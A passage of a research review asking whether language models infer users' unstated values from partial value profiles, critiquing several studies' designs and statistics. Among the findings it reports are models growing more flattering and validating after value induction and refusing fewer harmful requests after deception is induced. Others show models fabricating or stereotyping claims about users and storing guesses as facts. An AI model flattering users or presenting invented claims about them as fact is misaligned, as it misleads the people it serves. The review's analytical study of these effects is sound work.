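They first repeated the comparison of value maps with a 40-item questionnaire. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match with people, the models scored between 71 and 88, depending on the model and on how the researchers mixed the ten prompts into a simulated population. Models from 2025 therefore still show the pattern that Rozen and colleagues found. Newer and larger models did no better, however. GPT-OSS-120B averaged 77, while the much older Mixtral 8x7B averaged 87.

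The mixture of prompts mattered more. Yehudai and colleagues cite a study in which about 53% of people have no single dominant value. When they used answers given without a value prompt to represent those people, the average match rose from 79 to 83.

They then gave the models five measures of behaviour and personality. For each measure, they calculated how strongly each value was associated with each behaviour across the simulated population, did the same with published human data, and correlated the two sets of associations. A correlation of 1 would mean that the model's associations followed the human pattern perfectly.

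| Measure | What the model had to report | Average match with human links |
|---|---|---|
| Charity game | Whether to keep 15 shekels or give them away | 0.78 |
| Everyday behaviour | How often it did each of 85 ordinary things | 0.73 |
| Personality | Its standing on the "Big Five" traits | 0.64 |
| Donations | How likely it was to give to each of nine kinds of cause | 0.45 |
| Prosocial tendencies | How often it shares, helps and comforts | 0.39 |

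The models completed the value and behaviour questionnaires separately, so they could not copy from one to the other. Qwen3-235B had the highest average across the five measures, at 0.68. Llama 3 8B had the weakest single result, with links between values and prosocial tendencies that did not resemble the human ones at all.

Some of this evidence doesn't show whether models infer unnamed values. In the charity game, a model told that it greatly values power can keep the 15 shekels it is offered without inferring anything about its other values. The models' high score on the game may therefore show only that they can apply the named value. The human benchmark for the game is also limited, since it comes from 46 business students.

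The everyday behaviour questionnaire is more informative. Its 85 items cover behaviours typical of all 19 values in the refined set, so a model prompted with the value of power also has to report how often it follows customs, seeks out thrills or helps a friend. Most of those behaviours reflect values the prompt did not name. The human data come from 1,857 people in four countries. A match of 0.73 on this measure is the best evidence so far that the pattern extends beyond questions about values.

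The match still concerns the direction of the correlations rather than their size. Suppose a value's correlations with three behaviours are 0.2, 0.1 and −0.2 in people, but 0.6, 0.3 and −0.6 in a model. The model would score a perfect 1 even though its correlations are three times as strong.

The results also depend on whether the profile defines a value or only names it. Yehudai and colleagues asked models to agree or disagree with statements about politics, ethics and personality. When the prompt included full definitions, opposing groups of values produced opposing patterns of agreement. For instance, models prompted with conservation or self-enhancement values agreed more with politically conservative statements, in line with research on people. When the prompt gave only the name of the value, the expected pattern was less consistent.

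Part of the apparent inference may therefore come from reading the definition. The definition of security, for example, mentions social order, which is also close to the meaning of conformity. A real profile might contain only "self-direction: very important", and the weaker result is probably the better guide to that case.

Real profiles may also come as questionnaire scores. In one condition, Yehudai and colleagues replaced the description of the value with a values questionnaire that a value-prompted model had filled in earlier. The average match with human links fell from 0.59 to 0.42, but models differed widely. GPT-OSS-120B did about as well with the answers alone (0.68) as with the description (0.66), while Qwen3-235B dropped from 0.56 to 0.17. This suggests that some models have trouble using a numerical profile at all, and would probably struggle to fill in its gaps. The condition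 does not test inference itself, because the completed questionnaire covers every value.

All five measures still take the form of questionnaires. The models reported what they do or would do, and the game involved no real money. The results count against the claim that models can only recite facts about values, but they don't show that an unnamed value would influence a model's advice.

### Predicting a real person's missing answers

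The studies so far compare simulated populations with human averages. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) come closest to the question of partial profiles in *ExpertIVS*, where they hid part of a real person's profile and checked the model's guesses against what that person had said.

The study sampled 480 respondents to the World Values Survey, 40 from each of 12 countries. The survey divides its questions into demographics and 13 other topics, including religion, ethics, migration, the economy, corruption and happiness. These topics are broader than Schwartz's values and, unlike them, are not arranged in a circle. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a different expert for each topic, turned each respondent's answers into a set of short written summaries, which together form that respondent's profile.

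In the leave-one-out test, the researchers removed one of the 13 topics from a person's profile and kept the other 12 and the demographics. The model then tried to answer the survey questions on the missing topic as that person would. The researchers repeated this for every topic and all 480 people.

When given expert summaries of a person's survey answers, the model matched the respondents' answers 57.4% of the time on average. The baseline, which presents the survey answers as a list of plain statements, reached 52.1%. Wang and colleagues report the gain as 5.3%, but it is 5.3 percentage points, or about a tenth of the baseline score. When nothing was missing from the profile, the model matched the respondents' answers 90.8% of the time.

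A match of 57.4% is less impressive than it sounds, because the scoring is lenient. On a question with four answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", the model only has to pick the right side, which guessing would do half the time. On a ten-point scale, it only has to pick the right group of answers out of three (1–4, 5–6 and 7–10). Some other questions require an exact match, so the overall score from guessing is hard to determine.

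The baseline doesn't settle this either, since it also gives the model a profile, but as a list. Summaries did 5.3 points better than the list. If the model had ignored the other 12 topics, their format should have made no difference, so the gain is some evidence that it used them. But the list might also have made the model perform worse than it would have with no profile. Wang and colleagues do not report how well the model does with no profile, or with demographics alone.

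#### Consensus and disagreement

Accuracy varied widely by topic. It was 71% for security and 67% for ethics, but only 46% for economic values and 42% for the ranking of national priorities. Wang and colleagues explain much of this with entropy, a measure of how divided people's answers are:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is the share of people who give each answer. If 90% of a country gives one answer and 10% gives another, the entropy is 0.47 bits, and someone who always guesses the majority answer is right 90% of the time. With an even split, the entropy is 1 bit, and always guessing either answer is right half the time. Accuracy and entropy correlated at −0.58, so the level of disagreement accounts for about a third of the variation in accuracy.

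Values that most people share were easier to predict than polarised ones. Nearly everyone condemns theft, so a model can get that question right without knowing anything about the respondent. People disagree about whether incomes should be more equal, so there the model has to use the profile. High accuracy on topics most people agree on is therefore weak evidence that a model infers values from the profile.

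The gains over the baseline are more informative, and were largest for religion (8.7 points), corruption (7.8), migration (7.7) and the economy (7.7). The gain for the economy is the most encouraging of the four for the inference view, because the economy is one of the most polarised topics. The gains for religion and corruption are harder to interpret, because the model could read part of the missing topic elsewhere in the profile. The demographic summary includes the person's religious identification, and the ethics summary covers their moral judgment of corruption.

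The gain also varied by country. It was 13.7 points in Britain and 11.1 in the United States, but only 1.3 in China, 1.0 in Kenya and 0.1 in Egypt. Wang and colleagues suspect that organised summaries help most in countries where people's values are more varied and conflicting. The model may also have been trained on much more text about how opinions go together in Western countries, in which case its inferences would be least reliable for users elsewhere.

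#### What demographics contributed

When Wang and colleagues removed the demographic details, accuracy on the topic missing from the profile fell from 57.4% to 54.8%. When the profile included a complete set of values, removing the demographic details made almost no difference (90.8% to 90.5%). The model evidently relies on demographics when the profile has no direct evidence about a value.

Nationality is probably an important part of this. In the leave-one-out test, the model predicted religion correctly 83% of the time for Egyptians and 43% of the time for Japanese respondents. Egyptians widely agree about religion, so a model would do well on them by predicting their most common answer. Removing the demographics doesn't fully remove nationality, because the model can often infer it from the values. Country was the easiest demographic detail to recover this way, and the model got it right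 every time for Germans. Some of the remaining 54.8% could therefore come from national averages.

Relying on group averages can be reasonable, since a person's country is some evidence of their likely values. But it differs from inferring one value from another, and the exaggerated gender and political gaps in Han and colleagues' data show how it can go wrong. If the founder's profile also mentioned that she was a 30-year-old woman from Ohio, the model might change its advice about her family more because of those facts than because of her love of independence.

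A fair standard for Gemini would again be a prediction from human data, made by a statistical model fitted to other respondents in the same country. If Gemini came close to that model's accuracy, the result would strongly support the inference view at the level of individuals. The survey is large enough to fit such a model, but Wang and colleagues didn't make the comparison.

In a free-text test, eight simulated people and one model without a profile debated topics such as whether to accept newcomers, over 40 rounds. Two other models judged how faithfully each speaker reflected the survey answers and values in their profile, and the expert summaries scored 92 and 84 out of 100 on the two topics, ahead of every alternative. However, the speakers had their complete profiles, so the debate measured how well a model expresses stated values. Repeating it without the migration summary in each profile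 would show whether the speakers still took the positions on newcomers that their real counterparts gave in the survey.

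## The case that unnamed values stay at the model's default

A language model could learn which values people tend to hold together and still not use that pattern when it gives advice. On the default view, the model follows a value profile as a short list of instructions, and its trained tendencies determine everything else.

The best argument for this view is that training does little to reward guesses about values the user never mentioned. Developers reward assistants for following instructions and for habits that suit most users, such as caution about money. Even perfect inference from one neighbouring value would barely reduce the model's errors, according to the earlier arithmetic.

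The view is also compatible with much of the questionnaire evidence. Value anchoring tells the model to answer as a certain kind of person, so it has to fill in that person's other values. A request for advice doesn't include that instruction. The view does rule out any influence of the named values on the unnamed ones. For a given model and question, an unnamed value should be equally strong whichever other values the profile names.

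### Requirements that a prompt leaves out

Software developers face this problem in practice because they write one prompt for thousands of requests and can't list everything they want. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how models handle the requirements that developers omit. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks, which were explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. The requirements came from existing prompts, brainstorming by GPT-4o and an analysis of models' mistakes. Those for travel advice included mentioning visa rules and warning about the weather.

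Each prompt named ten of the 20 requirements. The researchers rotated the selection so that every requirement appeared in ten prompts and was absent from ten others. Automatic checkers, which agreed with a human reviewer 95.6% of the time, then scored each response on all 20 requirements. The same design would suit partial value profiles.

When a prompt didn't state a requirement, the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini on that requirement fell by 22.6% on average and by 93.1% in the worst case. Yet in 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. Yang and colleagues call this guessing, which could mean either that a model works out that the requirement applies or that it does the same thing in every answer.

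| Kind of requirement | Share that models guessed |
|---|---|
| Format | 70.7% |
| Content | 39.9% |
| Style | 32.0% |
| Applies to every request | 53.2% |
| Applies only to some requests | 22.9% |
| Taken from existing prompts | 65.2% |
| Taken from an analysis of models' mistakes | 21.5% |

The breakdown suggests that the models were mostly following their defaults. They did well on features that suit almost any answer, such as an opening summary, and badly on those that depend on the particular request, such as a weather warning. Yang and colleagues suggest that developers build the common format requirements into models during post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. The figure in the bottom row is low partly because the researchers found those requirements by looking for things that models get wrong. On two further tasks, health advice and lesson planning,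 the share guessed was 25.1%.

The model's default can't be the whole explanation, though, because an unstated requirement would then score about the same in all ten prompts that omitted it. Instead, the scores had an average standard deviation of 8.9 percentage points across prompts, more than twice the figure for stated requirements. Each prompt ran on 100 test requests, so chance alone would produce a standard deviation of at most 5 points. When the researchers set aside requirements that conflicted with each other, the figure was still above 7 points for unstated requirements, compared with 0.8 for stated ones. For example, safety guidelines for people travelling alone conflicted with nothing else on the list, but how often they appeared in the advice varied widely from prompt to prompt.

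Defaults also change when developers update a model. After an update, 5.9% of requirements lost more than 20% in accuracy when the prompt didn't state them, almost twice the share when it did. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce skimmable text. Anyone measuring a model's default on security would have to repeat the measurement for each release.

Trained habits probably fill many of the gaps in a value profile too, because developers instil caution and warmth through the same training that produces opening summaries. The 41.1% figure doesn't carry over to values, though. A model that always mentions visa rules can meet that requirement for nearly every traveller who needs a visa, but the right emphasis on security differs between users, so a fixed emphasis would be wrong for many of them.

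The requirements also have no counterpart to the value circle. Without human data on which requirements go together, we can't tell whether the variation between prompts reflects sensible inference or accidents of wording.

### A trained prior that context can move

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, apply a similar idea to values directly. They model the values a system expresses as the product of its trained prior, the context in the prompt and any reasoning before the answer. In its simplest form, the model is a sum:

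v = v_P + Δv_E + Δv_C + ε

Here v lists the scores on Schwartz's ten values, and v_P lists those scores when the model answers directly with no added context. Δv_E is the shift due to context, Δv_C is the shift due to step-by-step reasoning, and ε is the remainder, including interactions between the two. On a strict default view, a profile that names one value changes only that value's entry in Δv_E and leaves the other nine at zero.

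The evidence for a stable prior comes from 106 models that each answered 242 questions from the World Values Survey in 625 different situations. The answers varied less than people's do. Of 21 representative models, 11 showed less variation than the most uniform national population in the survey. Most of the leading commercial models also resembled respondents with high scores for stimulation, power and self-direction, a type that only about 10.5% of people fit.

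This default is quite different from the lean toward universalism, benevolence, conformity and security reported in the review of model psychometrics. The two accounts cover different models and measure values differently, so a researcher can't use the default from one study to interpret the shifts in another.

#### Swings and rigidity

Zhang and colleagues argue that models show both "swing", where answers change between runs or wordings, and "rigidity", where models tend to return to the same stance despite correction. They begin with a task in which GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 predicted the emoji that goes with a tweet. At a low randomness setting, answers to over half of the questions varied across five runs. Even so, on a scale from 0 to 1, consistency exceeded accuracy by 0.39 for GPT-4o and 0.53 for DeepSeek-V3, so the models often returned to the same wrong answer. This is weak evidence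 about values because choosing an emoji hardly involves them.

The survey gives better evidence that values shift with the situation. Its 625 situations combined different levels of economic conditions, social norms, risk to the community and social hierarchy. Pressure from norms significantly shifted eight of the ten values, and hierarchy shifted six. Power, stimulation and hedonism moved most, while universalism and benevolence barely changed. Step-by-step reasoning also had effects, including small rises in hedonism and achievement. It made the models 10% to 14% less responsive to most kinds of context, but 13% more responsive to risk.

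A model's default therefore depends on the situation. If the founder mentions that everyone in the family has always held a steady job, the advice may treat excitement differently even without a profile. The comparison answer must respond to exactly the same question, including such details.

To measure rigidity, Zhang and colleagues tried to shift each value in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.2 3B, first with prompts and then with reasoning or further training. Prompts were enough for most values. In the first round of tests, power seemed to need further training in both models, but on a second dataset prompts alone shifted it far enough. Prompts did not shift tradition enough in either round. If a value barely changes under a direct instruction, it will probably also stay at its default when a profile omits it, which would tell us little about whether the model makes inferences.

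#### Steering one value and watching the other nine

The most direct support for the default view comes from Zhang and colleagues, who steered the same two models toward one target at a time, raising power or tradition, or lowering stimulation or universalism. The targeted value changed, and the other nine stayed close to their baselines.

The finding that unnamed values stay "close" to the default doesn't exclude modest inference, because inference might shift them only slightly. In one case, a prompt raised the power score of Qwen2.5-7B from 0.44 to 0.85, a shift of 0.41. If all ten values vary equally and have the average correlations from *Value Faces*, a model that inferred perfectly would raise achievement, which is next to power on the circle of values, by about 0.11 (0.26 × 0.41). It would lower universalism, on the opposite side, by about 0.07. Shifts that small are easy to overlook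 on a chart of all ten values.

The results from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.2 3B count against large shifts such as those Han and colleagues found in GPT-4o, where naming power lowered universalism twice as much as it raised power. But both are small models, and larger ones may connect values more strongly.

An older result fits neither the default view nor the inference view. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) gave models a 21-item version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire and appended the name of a value to the prompt. Unrelated value names changed the models' answers more than the name that matched the question did. The finding is now mainly of historical interest, because the models date from 2024 or earlier and later studies that used full phrases or definitions got much clearer responses.

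The same study offers some support for stable defaults. Large models answered reworded questions about as consistently as people did, or more so. They were less consistent on controversial topics such as euthanasia, so a default may be easier to identify for career advice than for a moral dispute.

### Leaving one value out of the list

A survey can't show how a model handles a missing value when writing free text. *VIAS* (Mittal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) is a close test of this, although its values belong to organisations rather than individuals. It uses 21 principles that a company might want its AI system to uphold, including integrity, privacy and innovation. Each workplace scenario comes with a list of the principles it involves.

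For each scenario, the researchers chose one target value and had the model write two responses. One prompt listed all the relevant values, and the other differed only in omitting the target. In one scenario, an intern proposes a new algorithm that uses sensitive customer data, and the manager considers going ahead without consulting the privacy team. The relevant values are privacy, compliance, integrity and innovation. If innovation is the target, the second prompt lists only the other three.

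Mittal and colleagues wanted these pairs as raw material for activation steering, so they kept only the pairs in which the omission made a clear difference. An LLM judge labelled each response, and a pair had to pass several checks:

- The response to the full list complied with the target value.
- The response to the shortened list did not comply with it.
- Both responses complied with at least half of the other values.

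Each model had about 2,965 candidate pairs. The last column of the table shows how often the models failed to comply with a relevant value in a separate set of test scenarios when the prompt named no values.

| Model | Pairs kept | Share of candidates | Failure rate with no values named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 384 | 13% | 13% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 753 | 25% | 12% |
| Mistral-7B | 803 | 27% | 13% |

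Mittal and colleagues discarded between 73% and 87% of the pairs. In some of these, the model probably upheld the target value even though the prompt omitted it. But a pair also failed if the model neglected the target value when the prompt listed it, or if either response neglected too many of the other values. They don't report how many pairs failed each check, so the discarded share is only an upper limit on how often the omitted value persisted. The true rate could be much lower.

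The kept pairs are more informative. They show that the omitted value was missing from the response in at least 13% of cases for Qwen, 25% for Phi and 27% for Mistral. If an omitted value returned to its default, it should be missing about as often as when the prompt names no values. Qwen's figure is consistent with this, but for Phi and Mistral the value was missing at least twice as often as expected, which suggests that listing some values made them neglect the omitted one.

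One of the paper's hand-picked examples shows a similar effect. Phi upheld flexibility when the prompt named no values, but neglected it when the prompt listed six values, including flexibility.

The comparison is rough because the two sets of scenarios may involve a different mix of values. With no values named, the models upheld compliance, integrity and respect more than 92% of the time, but innovation only 33% to 39% of the time. If innovation was the target more often than it appeared in the test scenarios, that could account for some of the difference.

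These rates also show why persistence alone is poor evidence for either view. If a prompt lists privacy and compliance but omits integrity, the response will almost certainly still be honest. The model may have inferred that a company with those two values also cares about integrity, or it may write honest responses whatever the prompt says. Innovation is a better value to test, because models usually neglect it by default.

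The design would be much more useful if the model responded to each scenario a third time, with no values named. Researchers could then select the scenarios in which the model upholds innovation with the full list but neglects it with no list. If the model also upheld innovation in many of these scenarios when only innovation was missing from the list, its default could not explain the result. Researchers would still need human data on which organisational values go together to decide whether the shift from the default was a reasonable inference.

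### When both views predict the same advice

The same problem arises in the job example. Suppose advice suited to the average user would rate 4.0 out of 6 on security, but the model's default is 4.5 because its training made it cautious. As in the earlier illustration, each standard deviation of importance changes the appropriate rating by 0.5. These assumptions and the average correlations from *Value Faces* give the following predictions, where "greatly" means two standard deviations above average and "little" means two below.

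| What the profile names | Security rating if the model infers | Security rating at the default |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction matters greatly | 3.83 | 4.50 |
| Self-direction matters little | 4.17 | 4.50 |
| Power and conformity both matter greatly | 4.48 | 4.50 |

Power and conformity are next to security on the circle of values, so a person who rates both highly probably cares about security too. That inferred rating is almost the same as the model's default. If a study tested only such users, the advice would suit them well either way, and the results would not show whether the model had inferred anything.

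The two views' predictions differ by 0.67 points for the profile with high self-direction. Comparing the first two rows is safer because the model's default cancels out. The inference view predicts that security will score 0.34 points higher for the user who cares little about self-direction, while the default view predicts no difference.

The best unnamed value to test depends on the model. Stimulation correlates strongly with self-direction, so inference should change it more than it changes security. But stimulation was already the highest-ranked value for most of the commercial models that Zhang and colleagues profiled. A model like that may describe the new business as an adventure for every user, so enthusiastic advice to a founder who prizes independence could reflect either inference or the model's default. A user who cares little about self-direction makes a better test, because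 the advice should become less enthusiastic if the model infers the user's unnamed values and stay the same if it doesn't.

The corrected GPT-4o figures from Han and colleagues are mixed evidence for the default view. When the profile named self-direction, security barely changed, which supports the view, although the expected shift was modest. Stimulation, which is much more strongly linked to self-direction in humans, rose.

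## The case that shifts in unnamed values are side effects or stereotypes

GPT-4o rated stimulation higher when it played a person who prizes self-direction, which matches the pattern in human data. But the match doesn't show that the model inferred anything about that person. A model that has learned to associate independence with adventure may write more about both because of that association, regardless of who is asking.

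On this view, unnamed values do shift when a model receives a profile, but not because the named values are good evidence about the user. Themes may be more strongly correlated in training data than the matching values are in people. Telling the model to express any value at all may make it warmer and more approving. Or the model may write for a stereotype, such as the risk-loving entrepreneur of business magazines, instead of the user. Any of these can shift a value in the right direction by luck, so correct shifts in a few well-chosen pairs of values can't refute the view.

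If shifts in unnamed values are side effects or stereotypes, they should occur even when there is no user to draw conclusions about. Some unnamed values should shift no matter which value the prompt names, and some should shift in directions that human data contradict.

### The tax on changing one value

*Value Alignment Tax* tests whether changing one value in a model disturbs the others. Its dataset has 264 short scenes, two for each combination of 12 countries and 11 topics such as work, family and religion. For each scene and each of 56 narrow values, a model wrote one action that expresses the value and one that suppresses it, which makes 29,568 items. The model under test responds to each action on a five-point scale, both before and after steering. The researchers convert the responses to scores between −1 and 1 and average them for each of Schwartz's ten values.

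If v is the steered value and w is any other, two of their measures are

gain(v) = average score for v after steering − average score before

deviation(w) = average shift in w ÷ |gain(v)|

The deviation is close to what a test of unnamed values needs, because it gives the movement of an unnamed value per unit of movement in the named one. The researchers define it but don't tabulate it. They report the tax instead, which depends on whether values shift together from one item to the next:

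tax = √(sum of the squared correlations between the shifts in each pair of values) ÷ √10

The tax can miss a large side effect. If steering toward security lowered stimulation by about 0.3 on every item, the shifts in the two values would hardly correlate across items, so the tax would stay low.

To steer by prompting, the researchers gave four models a definition of the target value and two, four or eight examples of decisions that fit it. Across all 48 combinations, the gain ranged from −0.18 to 0.83, but the tax stayed between 0.09 and 0.15. The tax was 0.13 both when steering worked best, with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and when it backfired most, with GPT-4o-mini. The researchers correctly conclude that similar gains can come with different taxes. But a tax that barely depends on the gain may be mostly ordinary variation in a model's ratings. Comparing two runs of the same unsteered model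 would show how much of the tax is such variation.

The tax is also small. A tax this far below 1 is possible only if the sum leaves out each value's correlation with itself. In that case, a tax of 0.12 means that the shifts in two values typically have a correlation of about 0.04.

The researchers also trained the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, with supervised fine-tuning, which uses example answers, and with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives the gain, followed by the tax, and the last two columns give averages over saved stages of training.

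| Target for Qwen3-4B | Prompting | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthen security | 0.12 to 0.16; tax 0.11 | −0.12; tax 0.10 | −0.15; tax 0.12 |
| Weaken power | 0.07 to 0.09; tax 0.10 to 0.11 | −0.01; tax 0.12 | 0.09; tax 0.14 |
| Weaken hedonism | 0.39 to 0.45; tax 0.09 to 0.10 | 0.07; tax 0.12 | 0.09; tax 0.12 |
| Weaken stimulation | 0.50 to 0.56; tax 0.12 | 0.25; tax 0.11 | 0.08; tax 0.11 |

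For every target, prompting did about as well as either kind of training, or better. In these averages, supervised fine-tuning had a clearly higher gain than preference optimisation only for stimulation, although the researchers write that it reached higher gains with only modest increases in the tax. Both training methods made the model express less security when the aim was to increase it.

One of the paper's examples is better evidence for side effects than the tax. In a scenario set at a crowded health fair, the unsteered model's response was to help families find services and offer to watch their children. After steering against power, its response was to wait quietly and let the families manage alone. A person who doesn't care about status or control has no reason to stop helping, and power is opposite concern for others on the value circle. The model seems to have treated low power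 as passivity. The researchers chose their examples because the outputs changed a lot, so this one doesn't show how common such shifts are.

Like Chang and colleagues' measure of orthogonality, the tax also counts shifts that human data would justify.

### Values expressed in the model's own voice

In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) told or trained models to express a value in their own writing. They chose 15 values that readers could recognise in a chatbot's replies, including empathy, honesty, creativity, humour, justice and, as negative cases, deception and violence. The models had no user profile, so a shift in another value can't be an inference about a user.

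To build the training data, the researchers had a Mistral model list the values expressed in four public collections of paired responses. They kept the pairs in which only one response expressed the target value, and trained eight open models with 8 to 13 billion parameters to prefer that response. They then gave each model 6,360 writing requests on political topics. The table shows how often the output expressed the target value, averaged across the eight models.

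| Models | No induction | Prompting only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three base models, before post-training | 1.6% | 1.6% | 8.2% | 24.1% |
| Five models after some post-training | 2.8% | 34.4% | 4.2% | 39.2% |

Prompting had no effect on the base models, and training alone had very little effect on the others. A product built on a finished assistant would presumably put a value profile in the prompt, so the prompting column is the relevant one.

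The two methods differ in only one other result, the number of different values in the output. Prompting reduced this number in every model, while training left it about the same or raised it slightly. Naming one value in a prompt therefore seems to keep some of the others from appearing, as listing values seemed to do for Phi and Mistral in Mittal and colleagues' study. Neither the inference view nor the default view predicts this effect.

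Arora and colleagues combined prompting with training for their remaining results, so it is unclear which caused a given change. They report that related values appeared together: innovation with creativity, understanding with empathy, and fairness with justice. Some of these pairs are close to synonyms, and a judge that finds justice in a text will often list fairness too.

The lists also rank values by how often they appeared, not by how much they rose. Respect was among the five most frequent values for 12 of the 15 targets in the post-trained models, which suggests that the models express it by default. Values that appeared on only one or two lists are better evidence of a shift. Equality, for example, made the top five only for justice.

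Values that contrasted with the target also appeared. When the researchers tried to induce deception in the post-trained models, the most common values were transparency and accountability, and for violence they were respect and understanding. Arora and colleagues attribute this to safety training taking precedence. It might also mean that the target had no effect on those models.

#### Approval and refusals

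The evidence for a general change in tone comes from a separate benchmark, in which an LLM judge looks for 14 human-like behaviours. The models showed more empathy and validation (affirming the user's opinions and feelings as legitimate) whichever value the researchers induced, including open-mindedness, justice and personalisation, none of which requires agreeing with anyone. Arora and colleagues conclude that the models became more sycophantic (inclined to flatter or agree with the user), but they inferred this from the validation scores and did not test whether the models agreed with false claims.

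If a value profile has the same effect, the would-be founder would get a more approving answer whatever values the profile named. A judge might then score the advice higher on self-direction and stimulation because it praises the plan, and lower on security because it raises fewer objections. The value circle predicts the same shifts for someone who prizes independence, so anyone who tested only that profile would mistake flattery for inference. Testing a profile that names tradition would expose the problem, because the human pattern then predicts more caution about the plan.

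Refusals of harmful requests rose after the researchers induced empathy, honesty, legality or privacy, and fell after they induced deception or violence. Inducing creativity lowered refusals more than inducing deception or violence did, although creativity has no obvious link to harm. The averages combine base and post-trained models, so they are weak evidence of how a finished assistant would behave with a value named in its prompt.

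### Claims about a user from three facts

Stereotypes are easier to study when the model is given facts about a user. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, wrote or collected profiles of 150 fictional people, each with 15 attributes, and revealed three facts about each person to a model. The model was told, for example, that one user works as a software engineer at a start-up in Seattle, went rock climbing last weekend and has a cat that knocked over their coffee. It then completed six tasks for each user, such as choosing a birthday gift or describing their home.

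An LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.7, extracted every claim about the user and sorted it into one of four classes. The shares below are averages across 12 models.

| Class | What supports the claim | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | A revealed fact | A user who went climbing enjoys climbing | 25.9% |
| Reasonable | One common-sense step from a fact | A user watching anime at 4 a.m. may be a night owl | 32.5% |
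| Stereotype | An association with a group | A software engineer has a modern, functional apartment | 10.5% |
| Fabricated | Nothing | A climber with a cat wants a partner who shares their passion for adventure | 31.1% |

Sun and colleagues call the last two classes over-inference. It made up 41.6% of claims on average, ranging from 35% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 49% for Qwen3-8B. GPT-5.5 was at 38.5%, so over-inference isn't confined to old or small models. The judge's labels look fairly reliable, since a human who couldn't see them agreed on 90% of 400 claims. With only one annotator, though, we can't tell how much people would differ on these labels.

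Over-inference includes fabrications as well as stereotypes. Stereotypes made up 10.5% of claims, and fabrications were three times as common. Many fabrications came from the kind of text the user requested. In letters of recommendation, 40% of claims were fabrications and only 8% were stereotypes, because such letters always praise someone's leadership. When describing homes, models added warm lighting and a few plants. They might do this for anyone, in which case these details are defaults and not shifts. Running the models with no facts about the user would test this. The stereotype rate, which reached 20% for descriptions of homes, is therefore a better guide than the over-inference rate to how often a model relies on a stereotype.

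A third of the fictional people fit a common stereotype, a third defied one and the rest did neither. Models over-inferred less often about people who defied a stereotype (37.0% of claims) than about people who fit one (44.8%), and this held for all 12 models. A likely reason is that the revealed facts often include the surprising detail. For example, one man teaches kindergarten, has just knitted a scarf and lifts 500 pounds, and few stereotypes fit all three facts. This suggests that models respond to evidence about the individual when they have it. However, the rate measures only whether the evidence supports a claim, so it doesn't show whether claims about unusual people were wrong more often.

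The study concerns attributes such as homes and hobbies, and it gave the models facts rather than values. The task closest to value inference was naming what stresses the user most, and over-inference on that task was 40%.

### When models write the whole person

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, found that errors about single users add up across many users rather than cancel out. The researchers began with combinations of age, sex, race and state drawn from American census data. Language models then added income, education and occupation, followed by political affiliation and leisure preferences, and in the fullest version a free-form description. A model answered survey questions as each of these people. The study used about a million personas and six open models.

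When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the personas and cast their votes, the simulated 2024 election came closest to the real result with profiles that contained only census data. Each added layer of detail moved the vote left, and with the fullest descriptions the Democrats won every state. Simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections showed the same drift, though the models had probably seen those results in training.

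On other subjects, more detailed personas more often preferred an expensive, environmentally friendly car to a cheap one, the humanities to science and engineering, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*. There are no real answers to compare these preferences with, but Li and colleagues also found that the descriptions became more positive in tone as models added detail, which fits the drift toward empathy and approval that Arora and colleagues saw.

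Part of this could come from guesses that are each sensible on their own. If 60% of a group votes one way and a model gives every member the likeliest vote, the simulated group votes that way unanimously. But that error would also exaggerate Republican leads, so it can't explain a Democratic sweep, and the details the model adds must themselves lean in one direction.

The census profiles name no values, so the study doesn't test how a model completes a profile that names some. It does show what can go wrong if developers let a model write the missing parts of a profile and then treat the result as data.

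### A stereotype is also an inference

Supporters of the inference view have a good reply to much of this evidence, which is that value inference and stereotyping both use a pattern across people to estimate something about one person. Guessing that a software engineer lives in a modern apartment does this, and so does guessing that someone who prizes independence also likes novelty. Sun and colleagues accept that such priors are not unreasonable, but they define stereotyping as applying group statistics to an individual. By that definition, the human standard for value inference is also a stereotype.

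A stated value is more direct evidence of a user's own priorities than a job title, which mainly shows what group they belong to. But this is a matter of degree, and a strong link between a job and a value could be more informative than a weak link between two values. Calling a shift a stereotype therefore doesn't settle whether it is warranted. It is more useful to ask how the shift is wrong for the individual, whether in its direction, its size or the confidence with which the model presents it.

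Even the best possible guesser would get the direction of some shifts wrong, because many people depart from the usual human pattern. Evidence for the side-effect view must therefore come from shifts in a direction that is wrong for most people, like the one at the health fair.

Models have done worst at getting the size of shifts right. Han and colleagues' data showed exaggerated gender and political gaps, and a large enough overshoot is worse than no shift at all.

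A model can get both of these right and still be too confident. Under the illustrative correlations used earlier, 88% of people at +2 on self-direction are above average on stimulation, which is enough to mention that the founder might enjoy the challenge. Only 63% are below average on security, which is too few to justify "since you don't mind losing a steady salary". Advice that begins "if a steady salary matters to you" would serve users whether or not they value security highly. An LLM judge that rates only how strongly a text expresses security might score the two phrasings similarly, so a test should also record whether the model presents a guess as a fact.

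Models can be careful about what they infer when asked directly, but they lose this caution when writing a letter or a description. When Sun and colleagues asked models what they could infer from the three facts, the judge marked only 0.7% to 4.6% of the inferences as incorrect. Asking a model to check its own text afterwards helps only somewhat, and the weakest models are the most lenient. Qwen3-8B classed 13% of its own claims as over-inference, while the judge classed 49% that way.

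Overconfidence gets worse if a system stores its guesses. In a small trial with two fictional users, GPT-5.5 had stored 125 inferred attributes after eight rounds of conversation. It kept the entry "urban professional lifestyle" after one user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. Its instructions favoured keeping old entries but allowed it to remove any that a new message contradicted. If a system saved "security: low" without marking it as a guess, the next model to read the profile would treat it as a value the user had named.

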